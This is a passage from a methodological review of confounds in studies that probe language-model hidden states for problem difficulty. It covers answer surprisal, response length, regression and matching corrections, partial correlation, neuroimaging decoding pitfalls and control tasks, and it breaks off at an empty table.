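where $q$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the answer tokens. The value at each position is more informative than the total, which falls as answers get longer. If hard answers are much less likely than easy ones, the measure may reflect surprisal. Matching the items on log-probability would test this, but the answer's probability may be a mediator, in which case matching also removes part of the effect of difficulty.

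Researchers can also supply wrong answers to test whether surprising text could explain a gap between easy and hard items. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) describes comparing a model's surprisal at "The answer is X" and "The answer is Y". For internal measures, the researcher can supply a wrong answer with the same number of tokens as the correct one, such as 1300 for 40×30. Suppose the measure averages 0.30 on correct answers to easy items, and 0.36 on both correct answers to hard items and equally unlikely wrong answers to easy items. Surprising text alone would then be enough to explain the gap.

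The first wrong token can affect only later positions, so the researcher may need to record some of the text that follows. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a word in a model's response while the model was writing, then averaged surprisal and entropy over the eight tokens after the inserted one.

Correct and wrong answers can also differ in how natural they sound regardless of the question. Liu and colleagues tested on another dataset whether Llama-3-8B gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong alternative. It did so for 98% of questions where its own response agreed with the dataset, but also for 81% of the others. Partial knowledge may explain some of the 81%. The researcher can estimate the effect of wording by measuring the same answer's log-probability after a different question. If "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" is almost as likely after a question about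 someone else's employer, its log-probability depends little on the original question.

The most direct check uses items that the model sometimes solves. The researcher records the measure once with the reference answer and once with a correct answer from the model itself. Any difference comes from the wording, since the question and the model are the same. This check again favours easier items, but repeated sampling helps to include harder ones. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, it has an 18% chance of producing at least one correct response in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. The rare correct response may still be unusual for the model.

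### Full solutions and bare answers

The reference answer can be a full solution or only the final result. Cabrera and colleagues found that harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so including full solutions makes input length vary with difficulty again. Cutting every solution to its first 50 tokens equalises the length, but those tokens might cover half of an easy solution and only the opening of a hard one.

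Human solutions also differ from a model's in notation, detail and phrasing. This difference may vary with difficulty if different people wrote the easy and hard solutions. The researcher can have one language model rewrite all the solutions in a uniform style, then check that they are still correct. The rewritten text is not the tested model's own, so the comparison with its own correct solutions remains useful.

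Supplying only the final result avoids most of these problems but leaves out the written reasoning. Suppose a model solves 80% of the hard problems when it writes out its working and 5% when it has to answer at once. Hidden states recorded with only the final answer supplied correspond to the second case, where the model mostly can't produce the result itself. A study should therefore measure accuracy without written reasoning at each difficulty level. If accuracy is close to chance on the hard items, the study is comparing answering with guessing. Studying how models work through hard problems requires freely generated reasoning, and the analysis then has to correct separately for the length of that reasoning.

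Memorised answers cause the opposite problem to surprising ones. A hard contest problem may have appeared in the training data with its solution, so the model could assign the correct answer a high probability without doing any calculation. According to Liu and colleagues, editing studies typically avoid the newest models because these may have been trained on the test data. A high log-probability could therefore reflect either memory or skill. To check, the researcher can change the numbers in the problem, work out the new answer and compare the two log-probabilities. If the original answer is far more likely than the new one, and the arithmetic is equally hard, the model has probably memorised the original.

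### Tasks with single-token answers

Restricting a study to tasks with one-token answers removes several of these problems. The answers have no later positions, don't differ in length and don't require averaging over easy words. The only state to read is the one at the last prompt token, which the supplied answer can't affect.

Curth and colleagues designed their family stories to have single-token answers. Each answer is one of 14 kinship words, such as "niece" or "grandfather". They left out in-law relations because most models split those into several tokens. Whether an answer is a single token depends on the model. For example, some tokenizers keep a three-digit number whole, while others split it into digits. Researchers studying several models therefore need to check every answer, including any space before it, with every tokenizer.

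The design doesn't guarantee that the model is about to give an answer at that position. Curth and colleagues used plain text without a chat template, even for models trained to expect one. On the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where the top prediction was often a blank line for filling in the answer. They think the missing template may be part of the reason. Reporting the total probability of all permitted answers would show when the model isn't about to give one.

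Single-token answers don't prevent selection bias either. For their patching experiments, Curth and colleagues kept only stories in which changing one relationship changed the model's top prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. Patching needs such a change, but for some models and story lengths fewer than 30 stories qualified. If the prediction changes less often in long stories, the long stories that remain are ones the model handles unusually well.

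Multiple-choice questions also have single-token answers, but some options have an advantage before the model has fully processed the question. Gupta and colleagues found that models usually move the permitted options to the top ranks in the first half of their layers and choose between them in the second half. When Pythia-6.9B had to label text as positive or negative, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. The model will therefore seem to reach the correct answer early when that answer is "positive", even if the item is hard. Each option should be correct equally often in the easy and hard sets.

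## Correcting for the length of the model's response

When a model writes out its own reasoning, the researcher can't fix the number of tokens in advance. Models usually write longer responses to harder problems, so response length can differ several-fold between easy and hard sets even when the prompts match in length, subject and format. Many internal measures change with the number of tokens alone, so a gap between easy and hard problems may reflect only the difference in response length.

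### Length, difficulty and correctness

Su and colleagues tested two small reasoning models, and in both, questions with longer responses had lower accuracy. On MATH, the correlation between response length and accuracy was −0.68 for DeepScaleR and −0.72 for R1-Distill. On GSM8K, it was −0.53 for DeepScaleR and −0.16 for R1-Distill.

Length is also related to correctness among responses to the same question. Su and colleagues ranked the ten responses to each question from shortest to longest and computed the accuracy at each rank. On MATH, DeepScaleR was most accurate in its shortest responses and R1-Distill in its second-shortest. On GSM8K, the best ranks were second and fourth. Some of the drop in accuracy among longer responses may come from the token limit, which cut off responses before they reached an answer. But *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM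 Reasoning* (2025) excluded unfinished responses and still found that correct ones tended to be shorter, for both easy and hard questions.

Response length can stop rising with difficulty on the hardest questions. DeepScaleR wrote less on the MATH questions that were harder for it, averaging 5,846 tokens on those that it and R1-Distill both failed every time and 6,646 on those that it solved at least once but R1-Distill never did.

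In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) tested the link between response length and difficulty on mazes. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a route. The number of steps A* needs is an exact measure of difficulty. On new mazes from the generator used in training, the length of the model's working roughly followed this number, but on mazes of a different type the relation disappeared. On 100 grids without walls, the model found only five valid routes and sometimes kept writing up to its limit of 32,000 tokens. A general reasoning model may behave differently, but these results show that a long response can indicate unfamiliar input rather than a hard problem.

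### Why longer paths look less direct

A random walk shows how length alone can change a measurement. Suppose a point takes $N$ steps of size $s$, each in a random direction. The path length is $Ns$. Because the steps partly cancel, the typical distance between start and end is only $s\sqrt{N}$. The ratio of net displacement to path length is therefore roughly

$$D \approx \frac{s\sqrt{N}}{Ns} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

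This gives 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.032 for 1,000, so the longer walk looks about a third as direct, although both follow the same rule.

The steps between successive hidden states aren't independent, so the ratio may follow a different curve. In a correlated random walk, each step tends to continue in the direction of the one before. *Random walk models in biology* (Codling, 2008) describes how the influence of the initial direction gradually fades. For long walks the ratio still falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but it is higher at every length than it would be with independent steps. If the states instead fluctuate around a fixed centre, the net displacement stops growing and the ratio falls as $1/N$. A researcher correcting for length doesn't know in advance which curve applies.

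Length affects other measures too. The total amount of turning along a path grows with every step, and the number of dimensions the states span can't exceed the number of states. An average over tokens doesn't automatically grow with length, but it depends on the mix of text in the response and can give a different result from a sum over the same tokens, as happened in HyperLens after fine-tuning.

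### Hidden-state paths before and after correction

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tested whether difficulty still affects the shape of the path after controlling for length. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Four were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the other two were QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning. Two of the six reasoning models shared a baseline chat model, so the study covered eleven models in all.

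Each model attempted 1,500 problems five times: 500 from competitive programming, 500 from MATH and 500 on Boolean satisfiability (SAT). In a SAT problem, the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. The difficulty labels came from a one-parameter item response theory model, fitted separately in each domain to the results of 32 models. Rank correlations between these labels and existing ones, such as MATH levels, ranged from 0.42 to 0.56.

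Gjølbye and colleagues recorded the hidden state at every tenth token in five layers, using only the working before the final answer. Their main measure, directness, is the ratio from the random walk:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Here $h_0, \dots, h_T$ are the recorded states from one layer. Directness is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that ends where it began. The second measure, curvature variability, describes how unevenly the path bends. It is the standard deviation of curvature along the path, where the curvature for every three consecutive states is one divided by the radius of the circle through them.

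To correct for length, they fitted a regression for each model and layer within each domain:

$$\bar D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\bar D_i$ is the average directness of the model's runs on problem $i$, and $N_i$ is the average number of tokens in its working. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of directness that the line doesn't predict from length. If the line predicts 0.05 for a problem and the observed value is 0.06, the residual is +0.01, so the path is more direct than expected for its length. The final step is to compute the rank correlation between the residuals and difficulty.

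In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness for the reasoning models was −0.73 before the correction and +0.41 after it. Paths were less direct overall on harder problems, but more direct than expected for the length of the response. The table shows the medians after correction.

| Domain | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
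| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Only programming clearly separates the reasoning models from the chat models. In SAT, the chat models show almost the same effect as the reasoning models, so training for reasoning can't be the only cause of the effect. In mathematics, the correlation mostly disappears instead of changing sign, although Gjølbye and colleagues describe the change of sign as common to all three domains. For the reasoning model based on Qwen 14B, for example, the correlation in mathematics went from −0.54 to −0.03.

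The small gap between the groups in mathematics is also uncertain because chat models don't mark where their working ends, so Gjølbye and colleagues had to infer the end from signs such as a boxed answer. Using a different cut-off changed the chat models' correlations by 0.09 on average and by up to 0.22, compared with a gap of 0.16.

Curvature variability showed a similar pattern. After correction, its median correlation with difficulty in programming was −0.52 for reasoning models and close to zero for chat models. In SAT, it was −0.07 for both. Much of a raw result can come from length. For example, a third measure, the number of dimensions needed to capture 90% of the variation in the states, had a correlation with difficulty in programming of +0.65 in the reasoning models before correction and +0.18 after.

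The mix of right and wrong answers doesn't fully explain the programming result either. The corrected correlation for directness was +0.40 among the reasoning models' correct responses and +0.10 among their incorrect ones. The relation therefore comes mainly from correct responses, which for hard problems are a minority and not a random sample.

### Choosing the curve for the regression

Gjølbye and colleagues tried three other corrections: a regression on $N^{-1/2}$, a regression with both directness and length as logarithms, and a comparison of problems within length bins. They checked whether each one ranked the models in the same order as the main correction. For directness, the agreement was 0.96 with $N^{-1/2}$, about zero with logarithms and −0.62 with bins. The negative value means that the models with the strongest effect under the main correction tended to have the weakest under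 binning.

Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning and chat models in programming remains under all four corrections. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement of −0.62 between two of the corrections, if that figure covers all eleven models. If the reasoning models all ranked above the chat models under both corrections, the agreement would be at least 0.5. They consider curvature variability more stable, but its median for reasoning models in programming ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 depending on the correction.

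Correcting for length with the wrong curve can create a spurious effect of difficulty. Suppose directness is exactly $1/\sqrt{N}$, so that difficulty affects it only through length. Easy problems make up 10% of the set and take 100 steps each, medium ones make up 45% and take 1,000, and hard ones make up 45% and take 10,000. A regression on $\log N$ leaves residuals of +0.022 for easy problems, −0.010 for medium and +0.005 for hard. After this correction, the hard problems look more direct than the medium ones, and the rank correlation between difficulty and the residuals is +0.34.

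Plotting the residuals against length would reveal this error. Gjølbye and colleagues did this for programming and found little remaining rank correlation for directness, so an error this large is unlikely. The plot matters more than the coefficient, because a rank correlation can miss a U-shaped pattern in which both the shortest and the longest responses have positive residuals.

A regression also needs comparable responses. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.76 between a score based on attention heads and response length. The correlation arose because the study pooled sets of prompts that differed in wording and whose average response lengths differed about 38-fold. Fitting the regression separately for each model and domain, as Gjølbye and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

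Researchers should also refit the regression for each new dataset. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared several signals for predicting whether an answer is correct. In six of eight models, response length lost more of its predictive power on new kinds of data than any other signal did.

### Response length in the prompt's hidden states

A model's hidden states already contain information about how long its response will be before it starts writing, so measuring them at that point does not avoid the problem. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict properties of a response from the prompt's hidden states. They tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base models. They predicted response length for general requests and the number of reasoning steps for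 problems from GSM8K and MATH.

The probe's predictions correlated strongly with the actual response length and number of steps in the chat models, and less strongly in the base models. When the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another, such as GSM8K and MATH, its predictions were less accurate but still correlated positively with the actual values. Length and number of steps were both easiest to predict from the middle layers. When asked to estimate their own response length, the models were much less accurate than the probe.

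Dong and colleagues call this planning, but a probe could predict length by recognising the type of request, since a request for an essay usually gets a longer response than a request for a date. They acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the model uses the information the probe finds. They also used only the most likely response to each prompt, so the results don't show how well the prompt predicts length when responses to the same prompt vary.

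A difficulty probe may therefore be detecting the expected length of the response. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the reasoning starts predicted the number of reasoning tokens on MATH with a correlation of 0.84. They then subtracted the average hidden state for level 1 problems from the averages for levels 2 to 5. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99.

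Adding a small multiple of this difficulty vector to the hidden states made the reasoning longer. Subtracting it made the reasoning shorter and generally lowered accuracy, while the final answer stayed about the same length. Lugoloobi and Russell also found that shifting hidden states towards "easy" shortened responses, but in their experiment accuracy rose.

Other experiments found no such effect. When Gjølbye and colleagues shifted the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model along a difficulty direction, the length of its reasoning changed by no more than 5%. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, shifting the states changed the probe's output but not the length of the reasoning, at the strength tested. One likely reason is that Gjølbye and colleagues used regression to remove length from both the hidden states and the difficulty values before looking for the direction. Sheng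 and colleagues did not, so their vector could contain information about length as well as difficulty.

Difficulty probes can also detect more than response length. With length removed in the same way, probes on reasoning models still explained 22% to 37% of the variation in programming difficulty, compared with about 4% for simple properties of the prompt, such as its word count. These figures are for the best combination of layer and position, so they are somewhat optimistic. Researchers can similarly test whether their own probe still ranks problems by difficulty when the problems have similar average response lengths.

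### Fixed windows

Using only the first 100 tokens of every response gives each one the same number of hidden states, at the same distance from the prompt, so no regression on length is needed. Early tokens can be informative. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used similar windows to predict whether a response would end in a correct answer. After eight reasoning tokens, a linear probe had an AUC above 0.80, while the best predictor based on the entropy of the next token and the length so far reached 0.59.

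The window covers different stages of the work on easy and hard problems, which is also a drawback of cutting reference solutions to a fixed length. A longer window covers more of the hard solution but excludes more of the short responses. The window also doesn't remove information about the expected length, which is present before the first token of the response.

Unlike a fixed window, a maximum number of tokens lets shorter responses contribute fewer tokens. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) averaged hidden states from up to the first 8,192 tokens of each response. In such an average, a 2,000-token response contributes 2,000 states and a 10,000-token response contributes 8,192, so the longer response has about four times the weight. Averaging within each response first would give them equal weight, but the longer response's average would still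 include later positions.

### Relative positions

Another option is to compare responses at the same relative position, for example a quarter of the way through. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) compared correct and incorrect responses this way, layer by layer. The method is reasonable if responses of different lengths go through similar stages. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this assumption. Its probes could estimate from a hidden state how far a model was through its reasoning, though less accurately in longer responses.

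For a random walk, this method removes the length effect completely. If the researcher keeps only the start, the end and nine evenly spaced points between them, every path has ten steps, and its directness is about $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ whether the original walk had 100 steps or 10,000. But each of the ten steps covers 10 original steps in the shorter path and 1,000 in the longer one, so if the paths tend to keep their direction for about 50 original steps, the shorter one will still look straighter.

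Measuring only the first tenth of each response still requires a length correction, because the number of tokens in that tenth grows with the total. Gjølbye and colleagues applied one and found that the corrected correlation in programming was already present in the first tenth and hardly changed afterwards.

Responses aligned by relative position also differ in absolute position. Halfway through, one response may be at token 200 and another at token 3,000, and their hidden states can differ because of position alone. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to estimate how many tokens Llama-2-7B had written so far while it summarized single sentences. Using the output of attention in the second layer, the network explained 95% to 99% of the variation in token count. The summaries were short, so the estimates may be less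 exact for long reasoning.

### Matched responses

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each response in one group with the response closest to it in length from the other group. It needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues used it to compare correct and incorrect responses from a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Of the 2,048 responses they sampled to 512 mathematics problems, 221 were incorrect. They matched each of these to a correct response, and the average lengths of the two groups then differed by 78 tokens. That difference is small for responses that often ran to thousands of tokens, but it doesn't show how closely the individual pairs matched.

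The goal was to find a direction in the hidden states that could help train the model. Using the difference between groups matched for length improved accuracy early in training, but accuracy later fell below the original model's. A direction based on 914 shorter and 913 longer correct responses improved accuracy throughout training. Differences associated with length therefore seem to have helped training, and matching removed them. But the matched direction came from about a quarter as many responses, so it may just have been noisier.

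Matching on length alone can pair responses to different problems, which may differ in subject and difficulty. Comparing several runs of one problem avoids this, but can't show how easy problems differ from hard ones. As with prompts, matching also favours atypical items, in this case long responses to easy problems and short responses to hard ones. The long responses may contain needless checking, and the short ones may be cases where the model stopped before solving the problem.

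Binning responses by length has the same weakness and leaves few responses in each bin. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) divided 50 GSM8K problems into three bins by response length for each of two models. Its score for hidden reasoning stayed positive in all six bins, but each bin had only 16 or 17 problems.

### When difficulty causes the extra length

All these corrections treat response length as a nuisance. But a model may write more because the problem is hard. In that case length is a mediator, and the uncorrected correlation of −0.73 for programming is a valid description of how the paths differ in practice. The corrected correlation of +0.41 describes only how they differ among problems that draw responses of the same length. Gjølbye and colleagues recommend reporting both.

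Even the narrower comparison can mislead, because length has causes other than difficulty, which can make it a collider as well as a mediator. Suppose an easy problem needs 500 tokens and a hard one 1,500, but the model sometimes wanders for an extra 1,000 tokens, which makes its path less direct. Among 1,500-token responses, all those to easy problems then contain wandering and none of those to hard problems do. The responses to hard problems therefore look more direct at equal length, although difficulty has no effect on directness except through length.

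This mechanism could produce a positive correlation like the one in programming, but one result from the same study counts against it. Gjølbye and colleagues had three small language models label the sentences in each response. In the four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, responses to hard problems changed strategy more often than their length predicted, and these extra changes went along with more direct paths. If changing strategy is a form of wandering, the example would lead us to expect less direct paths. The labels may miss other kinds of unnecessary text, such as repeated calculations.

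The same problem arises when studying the effects of training. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), one training stage made responses about ten times shorter. Adding log length to a regression reversed the sign of that stage's estimated effect on another behaviour. The study discarded this result because the training had changed the length, and instead gave the models target lengths and compared them at each target.

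A study of difficulty could do the same by asking for responses of about 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to both easy and hard problems. The researcher would compare internal measures by requested length, since selecting on actual length would bring back the original problem. But models don't follow such requests exactly. In the Korean study, with a target of 800 characters, the median response was 620 characters for one trained model and 1,062 for the original model. A length limit can also change the task, because a hard problem may be impossible to solve in 500 tokens.

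## Statistical adjustment and baselines when matching is impossible

Matching sometimes leaves too few items to analyse, or only unusual ones. Researchers can instead keep every item and use regression to estimate how much of a result the confounders explain. They can also build a baseline that uses only surface features, such as length and vocabulary, and see how close it comes to the full result. If the model has attempted each problem many times, comparing attempts at the same problem holds difficulty constant.

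### Partial correlation and residualisation

The partial correlation between difficulty $D$ and an internal measure $M$, given length $L$, is

$$r_{DM\cdot L} = \frac{r_{DM} - r_{DL}\,r_{ML}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DL}^2)(1-r_{ML}^2)}}$$

The product $r_{DL}\,r_{ML}$ is the correlation that difficulty and the measure would have if length were the only link between them. Suppose the two correlate at 0.40, and each correlates with length at 0.60. Length alone would then produce a correlation of 0.36, and the partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.06.

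Residualisation gives the same figure in two steps. The researcher fits a regression of the measure on length and keeps the residuals, the part that length doesn't predict:

$$e_i = M_i - (\hat a + \hat b L_i)$$

They do the same for difficulty and correlate the two sets of residuals. Some studies residualise only the measure, as Gjølbye and colleagues did when they corrected the geometry of reasoning paths. In the example, this gives 0.04/0.8 = 0.05, close to the partial correlation. But if difficulty and length correlated at 0.90, residualising only the measure would give less than half the partial correlation.

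Small partial correlations are hard to interpret. With 200 items, the 95% interval around 0.06 runs from about −0.08 to 0.20, and a study would need about 2,000 items for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. The result also depends heavily on how strongly length correlates with each of the two variables. If both of those correlations were 0.50, the partial correlation would be 0.20, and if both were 0.65, it would be −0.04.

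The formula can't show whether the adjustment was appropriate. If length is a mediator, the adjusted correlation of 0.06 leaves out any effect that difficulty has through length. Adjusting for a collider can create a correlation between unrelated variables. For example, if difficulty and the measure are uncorrelated but each correlates at −0.50 with correctness, controlling for correctness changes their correlation from zero to (0 − 0.25)/0.75 = −0.33.

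### Curves, proxies and missing overlap

As with response length, a regression that assumes the wrong curve can leave bias. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of prompts with 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens, where each doubling of length raises average difficulty and the average measure by one unit. Among prompts of the same length, the two vary independently, each with a variance of 0.4. For both variables, the averages at the four lengths differ from a straight-line fit by −0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.2. Because both have the same average errors, their partial correlation is 0.20. It would be zero if the regression used the logarithm of length.

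Bias also remains when the recorded variable is only a proxy for the true confounder. Suppose one confounder explains the whole correlation of 0.40 between difficulty and the measure. The partial correlation is still 0.11 if the proxy correlates at 0.90 with that confounder, and 0.25 if it correlates at 0.70. The 0.06 in the first example is what would remain if difficulty had no effect and prompt length correlated at 0.95 with the real cause. Word counts and broad subject labels may well correlate less strongly than that with the true confounders.

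Regression works worst when easy and hard prompts barely overlap in length. Suppose the easy prompts average 100 tokens and the hard ones 400, and no easy prompt is as long as any hard one. Regardless of difficulty, the measure rises by 0.001 per token up to 200 tokens and then stays level, so it averages 0.30 on the easy prompts and 0.40 on the hard ones. A researcher who extends the trend of the easy prompts expects 0.60 at 400 tokens and concludes that difficulty lowers the measure by 0.20. A researcher who extends the flat trend of the hard prompts concludes that difficulty raises it by 0.10. Neither set contains the data needed to settle the question. As with length bins, the analysis should therefore cover only the range where both sets have items.

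A strong correlation between difficulty and length makes estimates less precise even when the ranges overlap. In a regression with both variables, the standard error for difficulty grows by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-r_{DL}^2}$, where $r_{DL}$ is the correlation between them. This factor is 1.25 for a correlation of 0.60 and 3.2 for 0.95.

### Lessons from brain imaging

Neuroscientists met similar problems when they began decoding, which means training classifiers to tell from patterns of brain activity what a person was seeing or doing. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, showed that decoding can be affected by confounders that older methods remove. Suppose half the participants respond more slowly when they follow rule A and the other half when they follow rule B. Differences in brain activity that depend on response time cancel out in the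 group average. But a classifier trained on one participant can use these differences whichever rule is slower. Its accuracy doesn't show which rule that was, so averaging accuracies across participants doesn't remove the effect. Woolgar, Golland and Bode describe the problem as one of "directionless summary statistics".

Researchers can make the same mistake with language models by training a separate difficulty probe on each dataset and averaging the AUCs. If the hard prompts are longer in half of the datasets and shorter in the other half, prompt length is unrelated to difficulty overall, but each probe can still use length to predict difficulty within its own dataset.

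Todd and colleagues tried to decode from brain scans which of two rules a participant was following. Once they had removed the effect of response time, decoding was no longer better than chance in many places where it had been before. But according to *Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes*, other researchers looked for an effect of response time on the decoding of tasks and found none. Todd and colleagues criticised only claims that a brain region represents some piece of information. In a passage that Discover quotes, they accept claims that a region "can predict" behaviour. The same distinction between representing and predicting applies to difficulty probes.

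Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested two common corrections. They predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans while controlling for brain size, which alone predicted gender fairly well. The first correction, counterbalancing, drops participants until brain size and gender no longer correlate. It discarded 46% of the participants for one type of scan. Performance often went up, even though the sample was smaller and the correction should have removed useful information.

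Performance rose because of which participants were dropped. In a simulated dataset that Snoek and colleagues picked because it showed the effect clearly, the classifier had misclassified 75% of the dropped cases and only 20% of the rest, and performance rose from 0.589 to 0.801 after the drop. The real scans showed the same tendency. The same problem could affect a difficulty probe trained on prompts that were matched by discarding items. A simple check is to apply the original probe to the kept and the dropped prompts. If it does much worse on the dropped ones, matching has probably made the task easier for the probe.

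The second correction was confound regression, which subtracts from each classifier input the part predicted by the confounder. When Snoek and colleagues fitted the regression to the whole dataset before cross-validation, performance sometimes fell significantly below chance. In the extreme case where the confounder is almost identical to the label, the regression forces the easy and hard averages to be equal over the whole dataset. If the data is then split into five equal parts and hard items average 0.01 more than easy ones across the four training parts, they must average 0.04 less in the fifth. The probe therefore learns a difference that is reversed in its test data. In simulations, the problem got worse with more inputs and with a stronger link between confounder and label. Difficulty probes are especially exposed to this problem because hidden states have thousands of coordinates.

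The remedy is to estimate the regression from the training items alone and apply it to both sets:

$$X_{\text{train}}' = X_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{train}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}, \qquad X_{\text{test}}' = X_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}$$

where $X$ holds the hidden states, $C$ the confounders and a constant, and $\hat\beta_{\text{train}}$ the fitted coefficients. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, used this procedure to remove the effect of name length. With it, Snoek and colleagues obtained plausible results above chance. Their preprint calls it the only appropriate method, while the journal version, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019), concludes only that it "appears" to be so among the methods tested.

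Snoek and colleagues point out that adding length to the probe's inputs can control for length in the coefficients of an ordinary regression but not in the accuracy of a classifier, because another useful input can only improve accuracy. Comparing a probe that receives only length with one that receives length and hidden states shows how much the hidden states add.

Researchers can also test whether a correction worked by trying to predict the confounders from the corrected data. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* did this for sex and recruitment site, using corrected brain scans. For a difficulty probe, researchers can try to predict prompt length from the corrected hidden states. Linear regression removes only linear effects, so a small neural network may still predict length when a linear probe cannot. The check should therefore use the same kind of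 probe as the main analysis.

*Outcome contingency selectively affects the neural coding of outcomes* added a check on the primary auditory cortex, a brain region that should have been irrelevant to the task. Language models allow a cleaner version of this check. A token in the instructions before the question can't receive information from the question, because attention covers only earlier tokens. If a difficulty probe beats chance there, the instructions differ between easy and hard items.

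### How much surface features explain

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* shows how much adjustment can change a result. Its probes predicted the difficulty scores in DeepMath with rank correlations of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.87 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a Qwen model, and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B. After controls for prompt length, topic and the entropy of the next-token distribution, the correlations fell to 0.10, 0.43 and 0.29. The paper stresses that they remain positive, but most of the association disappeared.

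Of the three controls, entropy may be a mediator, so controlling for it could hide a real effect of difficulty. But entropy can't explain the whole drop in the probe's correlation with difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, entropy's own correlation with difficulty was only 0.60, so controlling for it alone could not have brought the probe's correlation below about 0.75. To bring it down to 0.10, the three controls together must explain at least 71% of the variance in the difficulty ranks. Entropy alone explains 36%, so topic and prompt length must also contribute a great deal. The study would be more informative if it also reported the correlation controlling only for topic and prompt length.

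On 500 problems from MATH, the same probes had rank correlations of 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.25 for the distilled model and 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B, well below the unadjusted ones on DeepMath. When computed within each of the seven subjects and then averaged, the correlations were nearly the same, at 0.49, 0.22 and 0.43, so differences between subjects can't explain them. Narrower topics and length could still contribute.

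The difficulty probe in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* predicts the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B wrote in response to each of 497 olympiad problems. Twelve surface features explained 48% to 50% of the variance in the probe's predictions. Some of these features may reflect real difficulty. Problems that ask for the "least" value of something tended to get longer predicted reasoning than those beginning with "compute", and finding a minimum may well be harder, so the result doesn't mean that half of the probe's success is spurious.

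The table compares the predictors, including baselines, on how well they ranked held-out problems by response length and how well they then separated robust answers from fragile ones in 34 labelled cases.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with response length | AUC for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve surface features | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Word frequencies | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Hidden states | 0.77–0.79 | 0.88 |

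The word-frequency predictor counts the words in each problem and gives more weight to rare ones. It was about as good as the hidden states on robustness, so the 34 cases provide no evidence that the probe used anything beyond vocabulary. The 497 problems do provide such evidence, because the hidden states were clearly better on them. Prompt length alone had an AUC of 0.53 for robustness, so comparing the probe only with length would have made it look far more impressive. A study should therefore report its strongest surface baseline.

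### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Retraining the probe on shuffled difficulty labels shows what score the procedure gives when the labels are unrelated to the model's internals. This control matters most when researchers try many layers and report the best one. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* describes a probe with a published accuracy of 58.4%, but its accuracy averaged 50.1% across layers and was 55.2% when the layer was chosen without the test data. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer, would show how much accuracy that choice adds by itself. The paper acknowledges that its own comparison of probes and baselines lacks a shuffled control.

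Shuffling difficulty labels across all prompts can't detect confounding by length, because it breaks the link between length and label along with every other pattern in the labels. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length preserves the link between length and label. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still succeed by estimating length, so its score shows how well a probe can do using length alone.

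Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were concerned that a probe might memorise its training data instead of reading out something the model had computed. They gave every word a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a second probe on those labels. A high score on this task shows that the probe can memorise each word's label. They call the difference between the scores on the real and control tasks selectivity.

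*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapted the idea to positions in a response. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from written reasoning yields the correct answer when patched into a run without reasoning. Earlier states yield the correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by estimating the position. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, preserving only each position's success rate.

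| Average AUC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
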